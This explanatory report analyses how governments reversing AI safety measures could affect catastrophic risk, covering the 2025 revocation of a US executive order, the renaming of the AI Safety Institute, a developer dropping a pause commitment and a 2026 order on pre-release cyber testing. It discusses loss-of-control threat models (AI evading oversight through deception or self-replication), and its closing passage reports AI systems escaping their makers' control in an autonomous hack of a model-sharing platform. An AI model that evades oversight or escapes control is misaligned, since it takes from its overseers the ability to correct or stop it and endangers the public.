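# When governments turn against AI safety policy or abandon AI safety agreements: what it would mean for catastrophic risk

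## What a government can reverse, and how that could matter for catastrophe

Over the past few years, governments have tried to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing harm on a very large scale by imposing reporting duties on developers, setting up testing centres, passing statutes and signing joint declarations. A government or its successor can undo most of these measures. A reversal occurs when a government repeals, weakens or does not enforce an AI safety measure, or leaves an agreement. It can happen when a government that is indifferent or hostile to AI safety takes power, or when a state drops an international agreement it had accepted, whether or not its government has changed.

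An indifferent government lets safety measures lapse or go unfunded without opposing them as such, while a hostile government acts against the measures or those who follow them. A developer can go on testing its models as carefully as it likes under an indifferent government, but a hostile one may penalize it for doing so.

The evidence is stronger for domestic reversals than for exits from international agreements. Governments have already repealed and weakened AI measures at home, and the record of those cases is public. No state has left a binding international limit on advanced AI, because no such limit exists. Conclusions about what would follow such an exit are weaker because they have to be drawn from older arms agreements, draft treaties and models.

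### Which catastrophes, and where a reversal comes in

Catastrophic risk means the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control. Discussion centers on two kinds of event. One is large-scale misuse, in which people use AI to do deliberate damage, such as by designing a pathogen or attacking the computer systems that run a country's infrastructure. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems escape human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, classifies cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction.

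On misuse, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) relays a warning from biosecurity experts that frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, are improving at tasks such as pathogen design and so reducing the expertise an attacker needs. Loss of control is harder to define. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines it as AI systems coming to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), uses a broader definition that covers the risks that arise when humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

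As of August 2026, the Singapore Consensus held that evidence was growing for the abilities an AI system would need to bring about a full loss of control, but that systems could not yet do so. If that assessment is right, a reversal in 2026 affects the risk of misuse more immediately than the risk of loss of control. The effect on loss of control depends a good deal on how long the reversal lasts and what models can do by the end of it. The Singapore Consensus also described how control could be lost without an AI system escaping. People might deliberately release highly autonomous systems, or AI systems might gradually gain economic and governmental influence.

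A reversal is a risk factor for either kind of catastrophe, meaning that it makes one more likely without directly causing it. The philosopher Toby Ord used the idea in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* entry, which cites him, pairs it with the opposite idea of a security factor, which makes a catastrophe less likely. War between great powers is a common example of a risk factor, since it could kill on a huge scale through nuclear weapons or engineered pandemics. A safety measure that works is a security factor, so a reversal raises the risk by removing it.

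A reversal leads to disaster only if several other things also happen. Suppose a government repeals a rule that makes developers test, before release, whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. For a catastrophe to follow, at least one developer must then test less than before, and a model with the dangerous ability must reach the public as a result. Someone must want to use it to kill people and have the means to do so. The remaining defences, such as DNA suppliers that screen their orders and public-health services that catch outbreaks early, must also fail. Any one of these conditions may not be met. For example, the developer may keep testing out of prudence or because another jurisdiction still requires it.

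Competition between developers makes it more likely that repealing a safety rule will raise catastrophic risk. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, lists political turnover among the collective action problems that amplify other risks, because new leaders tend to favour competitiveness over cooperation and long-term safety work suffers. According to the survey, when developers race, dangerous abilities reach bad actors before security measures are ready, and researchers have less time to test whether a model does what its makers intended. One company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems. A common rule is therefore valuable partly because it binds a developer's rivals, and a developer cannot replace that protection by continuing to follow the rule voluntarily after repeal.

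### Ways of undoing a measure

A government can undo a measure in at least six ways:

- Repeal removes the measure itself. In January 2025 President Donald Trump revoked his predecessor Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI (an executive order is a US president's instruction to federal agencies), and with it a duty on companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government.
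- Defunding leaves a body standing and takes away its money. Trump's memorandum of 7 January 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), told agencies to stop taking part in or paying for a list of United Nations entities, among them the UN Register of Conventional Arms, as far as the law permits.
- Non-enforcement leaves even the budget alone: a regulator keeps its power to fine AI developers and never opens a case.
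- Withdrawal means leaving an agreement openly, under its terms or against them. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.
- Expiry requires no decision to leave. A cap on the compute (computing power) that developers may use to train a model might run for a fixed number of years, after which the signatories fail to agree on an extension.
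- Secret violation keeps the signature and breaks the promise: a state signs a limit on AI development and carries on in a classified programme.

In judging the danger, the main difference between these is how much warning each gives. Repeal and withdrawal have a date and a public text, so legislators, companies and other states can respond. Expiry gives the longest warning, but Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that developers who are confident an agreement will lapse can spend its last period preparing to scale up. Defunding and non-enforcement are harder to notice because the law's text doesn't change, and people may go on relying for years on a protection that has stopped working. A successful secret violation gives no warning.

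### How legal form affects the ease of reversal

The effort that a formal reversal takes depends on the legal form of the measure. The usual ranking, from the easiest to undo to the hardest, is this:

| Form | Who can undo it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration by governments | Any government that joined it | No procedure; the government simply acts otherwise |
| Company pledge | The company that made it | A decision by its management |
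| Executive order | The US president in office | One signature |
| Statute | The legislature | A new law; in the United States, a vote of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber against a veto |
| Ratified treaty | The government of any party to it | Usually formal notice and a waiting period, sometimes stated reasons |

The ranking is rough, since a company can drop its own pledge about as easily as a government can ignore a declaration. The pledge ranks higher only because a government official who dislikes it cannot revoke it and has to persuade or threaten the company. Some measures also combine two weak forms. *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (Nextgov, June 2026) reported on a new executive order that asks firms to voluntarily give the government early access to unreleased models for a security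 review. A later president could unilaterally revoke the order, and any company could decline to take part in the meantime.

The ranking is most doubtful at the top. A ratified treaty is hard to undo because other states are entitled to its observance and can impose consequences on a state that leaves. But those consequences may be slight. Finke concludes that if an AI agreement lacked shared technical controls over the parties' chips, great powers would comply mainly to avoid damaging their reputations. A promise of permanence doesn't help much either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the INF Treaty had unlimited duration. Russia still announced in 2025 that it too would no longer abide by it.

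In the United States, leaving a treaty can be easier than repealing a statute, which requires Congress. In a single memorandum in January 2026, the president ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international bodies and agreements, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which the Senate had approved in 1992. A treaty's obligations are therefore safer if Congress has also written them into domestic law, because a president who leaves the treaty is still bound by the statute. Even then, a statute that is not funded or enforced can have as little effect as a revoked order.

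### The added risk from a reversal

A simple formula keeps the different questions apart. Let p be the chance that a government reverses a measure. Let R(kept) be the chance of catastrophe if the measure stays, and R(after) the chance of catastrophe once it has gone. The overall chance of catastrophe is then p × R(after) + (1 − p) × R(kept). Subtracting R(kept), the risk that would remain anyway, gives the part that the possibility of reversal adds:

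added risk = p × (R(after) − R(kept))

Suppose, using invented figures, that a testing rule keeps the chance of catastrophe over some period at 2%, that the chance would be 3% without it, and that the rule has a 40% chance of being repealed. The possibility of repeal adds 0.4 × 1, or 0.4 percentage points, to the risk. Now suppose that a treaty has only a 10% chance of collapsing, but that its collapse would raise the risk by 5 points. The possibility of collapse adds 0.5 points, which is more than the testing rule's possible repeal adds, even though the treaty is less likely to fail. Estimating the danger from a reversal therefore requires knowing how much the measure reduces risk as well as how likely it is to be reversed.

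Dropping a measure that had no effect adds no risk. If a law obliges developers to file safety reports that nobody reads and that change no decision, R(after) equals R(kept) and the bracket is zero, whatever the repeal may reveal about the government's attitude. A reversal can look alarming without being dangerous, so assessing each case requires some account of how the measure had changed the behaviour of developers or states.

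Officials who reverse AI safety policies often dispute that the bracket, R(after) − R(kept), is positive. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026), speaking as director of the White House science and technology office, argued that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition and entrenches incumbents, and that controls adopted in the name of safety increase the danger of tyrannical use of AI. On that view, R(after) is no higher than R(kept) and may be lower. The bracket could also be negative for less sweeping reasons, for example if a badly designed limit drives development into secret programmes where nobody checks it. Much of the disagreement over AI safety policy is about the size and sign of the bracket, and rather little is about p.

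The formula also has a few difficulties. R(after) can be higher or lower than the risk in a world that never had the measure. It may be higher because a pause that ends early can leave developers with a stock of unused chips, and because other states may have taken fewer precautions in reliance on the pause. It may be lower because the testing methods and trained staff that a measure produced can outlast it. The terms also affect each other. If developers expect a limit to lapse and prepare for that day, as Finke fears, a high p raises R(kept) while the limit is still in place. All three quantities also change over time. The same two-year gap in testing could be nearly harmless with one generation of models and very harmful with the next, so a single figure for the risk of a reversal is valid only for a stated period.

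### What exists to abandon in December 2026

Only one AI treaty has binding obligations, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened it for signature on 5 September 2024. The think tank GPPi contrasts it with earlier, non-binding instruments because it places legal duties on the states that ratify it.

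Those duties have little to do with catastrophe. The convention aims to keep activities throughout the life of an AI system consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. It would therefore mostly not cover a company training a frontier model or a ministry building a military one. However, parties are to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant effects of AI on rights and democracy, including risks found in research.

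Each party to the convention declares whether it will apply the convention's principles directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it may amend the declaration at any time. Norway chose direct application, Ukraine chose other measures, and the EU declared that it would meet the obligation through its own AI Act. A party could therefore loosen its commitment on private companies a good deal without leaving the convention.

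Signatures have come faster than ratifications. *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention* (Wahl, 2025) lists 17 signatories after a year, including the EU, and the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) lists 21 by September 2026. China has not signed. The convention is not yet in force, although the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 and the Council of Europe calls the EU its "first Party". Entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a wait of three months plus the rest of the month in which that period ends. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* record showed only the EU's ratification. Even if four states had ratified the next day, the convention could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027.

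Once the convention is in force, leaving it will be easy. Any party may withdraw at any time, without giving a reason, by notifying the Council's Secretary General. The withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a notice given on 10 January would take effect on 1 May. Most international agreements make a departing state wait longer. Finke, drawing on an earlier study of 86 agreements, places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile.

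The United States signed the treaty under Biden, on the day it opened for signature, but has not ratified it. It therefore has no treaty obligations to withdraw from, and the Trump administration can keep it that way by doing nothing. Kratsios stated the administration's general position at the summit in New Delhi in February 2026: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, was slightly more accommodating in remarks Nextgov reported in June. He said the administration was highly sceptical of supranational bodies but saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes.

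In the formula, the convention has a high p and a bracket close to zero. A state that abandoned it would weaken a commitment to human rights and perhaps signal its intentions, but it would remove almost no barrier to an engineered pandemic or a loss of control. The other international commitments are even weaker. Governments have issued declarations at a series of AI summits, and the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Treaties that would limit AI development exist only as drafts. For now, the measures whose loss could change the chance of a catastrophe are domestic, and US measures are particularly important because so many frontier developers work there.

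## The United States in 2025: a safety order revoked on the first day

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, then the main US measure on frontier models, on 30 October 2023. It covered many subjects, from visas for engineers to the labelling of AI-made images, and only part of it concerned catastrophic risk. The most important passage in *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) required the Secretary of Commerce to make AI companies report to the government.

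### What the order required

The reporting duty applied to any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that performs well, or could easily be made to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its examples covered both large-scale misuse (helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and automating cyberattacks) and loss of control (evading human control through deception).

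Such a company had to describe its training plans, say who held the finished model's weights (its parameters) and how it protected them, and share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for flaws and harmful behaviour. The Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on these tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and a model's ability to copy itself. As worded, the duty covered tests that a company had chosen to run, and it set no standard for releasing a model.

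The reporting duty applied to training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (single arithmetic steps), unless the Commerce Department chose another threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousandth as much, presumably because a fairly small specialised model might already help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. At full speed, a cluster of that capacity could reach the main training threshold in about twelve days.

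An executive order cannot by itself bind a private company, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. He used a separate emergency-powers law for a plan to make American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could assist cyberattacks.

The order also gave agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. The Energy Department was to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats. The Department of Homeland Security had to report to the president on AI and weapons of mass destruction. The White House science office was to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require grantees to buy from suppliers that followed the framework.

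### How the reporting worked

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified. In September it proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) published for comment. Under the proposal, companies would declare each quarter any training run above the threshold that they planned for the next six months, and answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The answers would stay confidential.

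The reporting duty was narrow. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and that reporting would take them 5,000 hours a year in total. It also noted that the order's lowest threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". In late 2024, then, the system covered few, if any, models already on the market. Its value was mostly that it would have given the government some months' notice of the next generation.

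### The revocation and its replacement

Trump revoked the AI safety order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 orders and memoranda, and the AI order was 59th on the list, between one on Covid-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The reasons given for the whole list in the opening paragraphs concerned diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism", not AI.

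Three days later, *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave reasons specific to AI. It described earlier AI policies as barriers to innovation and made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed senior officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy. Where those changes took time, agencies were to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. The order also gave the White House 180 days to produce an action plan.

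The plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, appeared in July 2025. Most of it concerned speeding up AI development, building data centres and exporting American AI. But it also recommended that the government evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, fund research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and require institutions that receive federal research money to use DNA suppliers that screen orders. These recommendations took up several of the old order's concerns about catastrophe, but the plan did not bring back compulsory reporting, the only part of that order that had bound companies.

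### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The US AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing centre within NIST, survived the revocation of Biden's order. Lawfare, a law and national security publication, described the institute as "created in the wake of" the order, but Trump's list of revocations did not include it. Its position still weakened, and its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left on 5 February 2025, amid mass layoffs elsewhere in the government. In its report on her departure that month, the news site Context wrote that the administration had sidelined the institute.

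On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations" had long been presented as national security, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The institute had never had the power to impose standards. It did its testing under voluntary agreements with developers, and the new centre was to do the same.

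The statement's list of duties for CAISI reads rather differently from Lutnick's remarks. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with AI companies and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might endanger national security. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors in the AI systems of US adversaries and resist foreign regulation of American technology. Work on misuse therefore continued, at least on paper. Loss of control is harder to find. The 2023 order covered self-replication and the evasion of human oversight. Neither appeared in the 2025 statement, although it did include covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems.

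Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a turn from reducing long-term risks towards speed and global competitiveness. Staff numbers and budgets would be better evidence than the name, but the Commerce Department's announcement included neither.

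### What ended and what survived

Agencies had finished much of the work the order required by the time Trump revoked it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) that agencies had written their reports and recommendations and that anyone could still build on them. *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also predicted that finished work would stay in place unless agencies replaced it. But the duty to submit test results and the unfinished rulemaking stopped on 20 January.

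One of the finished products was the White House's national security memorandum on AI, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its first section states that it fulfils a task in the 2023 order. Trump's revocation order did not list the memorandum among its revocations, but directed the National Security Advisor to review all national security memoranda issued under Biden.

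| Measure | What happened to it in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Duty to report training runs, protection of weights and test results | Ended on 20 January |
| Duty to report large computing clusters | Ended on 20 January |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Halted before it took effect |
| Agency reports and recommendations | Already complete, and still available |
| National security memorandum on AI | Already complete, but subject to review |
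| Rules for federal agencies' own use and purchase of AI | Kept, with an instruction to revise them within 60 days |
| AI Safety Institute | Kept, and renamed CAISI in June |

The entries that ended are few, but they include everything in the order that obliged frontier developers to tell the government about dangerous capabilities.

### The administration's reasons

Trump had promised the revocation during his campaign. His platform, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, said Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The replacement order likewise called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that heavy regulation could strangle the industry. Lutnick's remark about censorship already showed the distrust of safety work that Kratsios expressed in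 New Delhi a year after the Paris summit.

The argument about competition with China was clearest outside the government. In 2024 Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Trump supporter, objected to the idea that Americans would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China pressed ahead. The official texts referred more generally to keeping American dominance.

These reasons fit some parts of the order better than others. The complaint about ideology was about its passages on discrimination and civil rights, and had little to do with reports on biological weapons. The complaint about burden applies to the reporting duty, but the burden was small. If 15 companies had shared the estimated 5,000 hours equally, each would have spent about 330 hours a year, or roughly two months of one employee's time. Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale, criticized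 the order as too long but declined to identify anything harmful in it.

A better argument for the administration is that the reports might have led to licensing, since a government that knows about every large training run is in a position to start licensing them. Someone who thinks licensing would give China the lead has grounds to object to the reports themselves. Whether that objection outweighs the loss of the reports depends on how much they improved safety.

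### Whether the revocation raised the risk

The reports could have lowered the chance of catastrophe. An official who read that a model gave real help with pathogens could have warned the company, alerted public-health agencies or asked Congress for a law. Information about how companies guarded their model weights could have shown officials which developers were vulnerable to theft. A company that must report its test results may also examine them more carefully.

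All of these depend on someone acting on the reports, and there is little evidence that anyone did. The Philadelphia Inquirer noted that little was publicly known about how the confidential exchanges worked in practice. There is no public case of a report delaying a release or leading a company to add a safeguard. That may only be because the exchanges were confidential. Hardly any model had crossed the threshold by late 2024, so there had also been little opportunity to see whether the system worked. In the formula, R(after) − R(kept) was probably close to zero on the day of the revocation and would then have grown as models became more capable and more of them crossed the threshold.

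The record mostly supports two arguments in defense of the revocation, that the order was largely procedural and that companies went on testing without it. The order was not wholly voluntary, because it included a compulsory reporting duty, but that duty required only information. Testing did continue, and in May 2025, four months after the revocation, the developer Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards for some models, chiefly against chemical and biological misuse. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar safety frameworks to Anthropic's by early 2026.

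That count is also relevant to a prediction critics made in the first weeks. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science adviser, told IAPP that the revocation would embolden companies to pause their adoption of safety measures. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who leads a research institute on technological risk at Cambridge, told Context that he feared leading American companies would stop developing safety frameworks. The companies did not stop, although they also had reasons to continue that were unrelated to federal policy, including new laws in California and the European Union. Google did remove a pledge not to build AI for weapons or some kinds of surveillance from its principles in February 2025. The timing suggests a link to the revocation, but the change concerned what customers may do with AI and did not address how Google tests frontier models.

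Voluntary testing could not replace the government's right to know. The revoked order had required companies to report alarming results, including companies that were careless about security. After the revocation, the government learned only what companies chose to share, and the least careful developer had the least reason to share. The June 2026 order on voluntary early access suggests that the administration came to see some value in this information. The 2026 order provided for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* found some of the new order's tasks similar to those in the order Trump had revoked.

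The direct increase in catastrophic risk was therefore probably small, and concentrated in the 16 months between the two orders. The change of policy could have had a larger indirect effect if it led companies to lower their own standards.

### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the clearest case of a company loosening a commitment after the change of government. It introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023, a month before Biden's order. Anthropic promised to apply matching safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability, and to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause.

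Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in a post accompanying the new version. The first was that the evidence of danger was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate", in which discussion of safety had gained little traction at the federal level. The third was that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which had judged that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national-security agencies.

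These rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) said that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

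Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards. It promised to maintain its protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals did, and to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also kept two narrower promises to delay. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also hold back if all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, until it matches them. The promise to delay no longer applies when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is also when a pause would hurt the company most.

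In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not keep. He added that "certainly this government is not going to help." Williams and Freund were more forgiving. They thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. The old rule also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

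The government's share of the responsibility is harder to determine. Anthropic gave the political climate as one of its reasons, but a company under commercial pressure may find that reason convenient. Anthropic had also begun loosening its policy by October 2024, when Biden was still president and his order was in force. The original policy let the company relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, issued that month, extended this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

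Keeping the order would not have solved the problem Anthropic described, because it required companies to report but never required a rival to adopt safeguards or to stop. The revocation more plausibly mattered because it changed what companies expected to come next. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic employee who led the policy's rewrite, recalled a hope that company policies would become a "floor" for regulation if political will was strong. If it was weak, he thought, they might be the best anyone could get. The revocation made it much less likely that Washington would soon make such policies mandatory for every company, which made a promise to pause alone worth less to the company that had made it.

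## The United States in 2026: government testing returns after new capabilities appear

In April 2026, fifteen months after Trump revoked Biden's order, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack. It gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. The model gave the Trump administration a reason to want to see AI systems before their release.

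Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, which means turning them into working attacks, but it could not tell whether the model was much better in practice at finding them.

The news site Leodex reported in *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street chief executives together to warn them about cybersecurity.

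The administration also already recognised hacking as a danger. Lutnick had included cybersecurity among the "demonstrable risks" he assigned to the testing centre in 2025. Officials could therefore act on Mythos without accepting the wider case for AI safety, and they did not retract their criticism of that case. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet on the order that followed in June, still praised Trump for eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies".

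Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements with NIST that let the agency examine their major models before and after release. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that the agreements did not include every frontier company and did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

### The order that Trump postponed

On 21 May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on early government access a few hours before it was due to take place. He himself argued for a lighter order. Leodex reported that he was concerned parts of the proposal could slow American AI development and weaken the country's position against China.

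The executive order Trump signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days to review new models, compared with 90 in an unsigned draft, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* identified that draft as the one Trump had abandoned in May. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston defended the order as a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry".

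It is less clear how much else changed. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as "nearly identical" to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, the day after the cancelled ceremony. If that was the draft Trump had refused to sign, the postponement changed one number and little else, or even less if the 90 days came from an earlier version.

The cut from 90 days to 30 probably matters less for hacking than it would for biology. Testers can run a model against practice targets within days, but a laboratory trial of whether it helps novices handle pathogens can take months. A three-month wait also puts a developer at a disadvantage when competitors release new models several times a year, and a voluntary scheme that few companies join would be of little use to the government.

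### How Executive Order 14409 works

Much of the June order concerns defending government networks and infrastructure. Section 3, printed in full in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. It gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a three-stage procedure.

The agencies first develop classified benchmarks that test how well a model can hack, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is above the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may choose those partners together with the government. Those partners, such as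 operators of critical infrastructure, could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Anthropic had done much the same with Mythos Preview.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be some time before public release. Officials might therefore have more than a month to raise an alarm, although the order does not guarantee them access after the partners receive the model.

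Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This rules out the step that opponents of Biden's reporting duty had feared, but it limits only what officials can do under that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and the government keeps its powers under other laws. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggested that the voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

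The administration was also willing to compel companies. By July it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider this episode alongside the order. Companies may well consider the suspension when deciding whether to volunteer a model.

The June order and the one Trump revoked in 2025 differ in what they cover and in what they ask of developers:

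| | Biden's order (2023) | Trump's order (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Test for coverage | Computing power used in training | Measured hacking ability |
| Dangers covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Duty on developers | Report training plans, protection of weights and test results | None |
| Government's own access to models | Not required | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees |
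| Main recipient | Commerce Department | NSA and other security agencies |

The newer order is better designed in two respects. First, it measures the dangerous ability directly instead of relying on computing power, which is only a rough guide to what a model can do. It should therefore cover small but capable models without also covering large, harmless ones. Second, government testers who have the model can look for problems that its developer missed.

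But officials can't apply the benchmarks to an unreleased model unless its developer lets them, so a company that doesn't take part also avoids the designation. The Congressional Research Service listed this as a possible gap, along with criteria that are too narrow and a review too short to find the risks. It also warned that a government store of sensitive model details would be a target for attackers. Funding is uncertain because the order relies on existing appropriations.

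Choosing the NSA also has drawbacks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stressed that the head of an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasted the classified benchmarks with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. There is a case for secrecy, since published tests would tell attackers what the government looks for and let developers train their models to stay just below the threshold. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials apply it equally to every company.

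The June order's biggest omission is that it covers models only on the basis of their hacking ability. A model that gave real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at attacking computers would not qualify as a covered frontier model. The Congressional Research Service saw this as part of a shift from AI safety, such as getting models to act on human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from outside attack. The order restored some of the government's ability to see one route to large-scale misuse, but it did little about biological weapons or loss of control.

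### The September order and the Joint Commitment

Concern widened over the summer because of reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. The most prominent incident was a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described the hack as the event that set off the new push for safety. The plaintiffs in a class-action suit blame OpenAI and argue that the autonomous nature of the incident is no defence. Duball also relayed a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised about model security months earlier.

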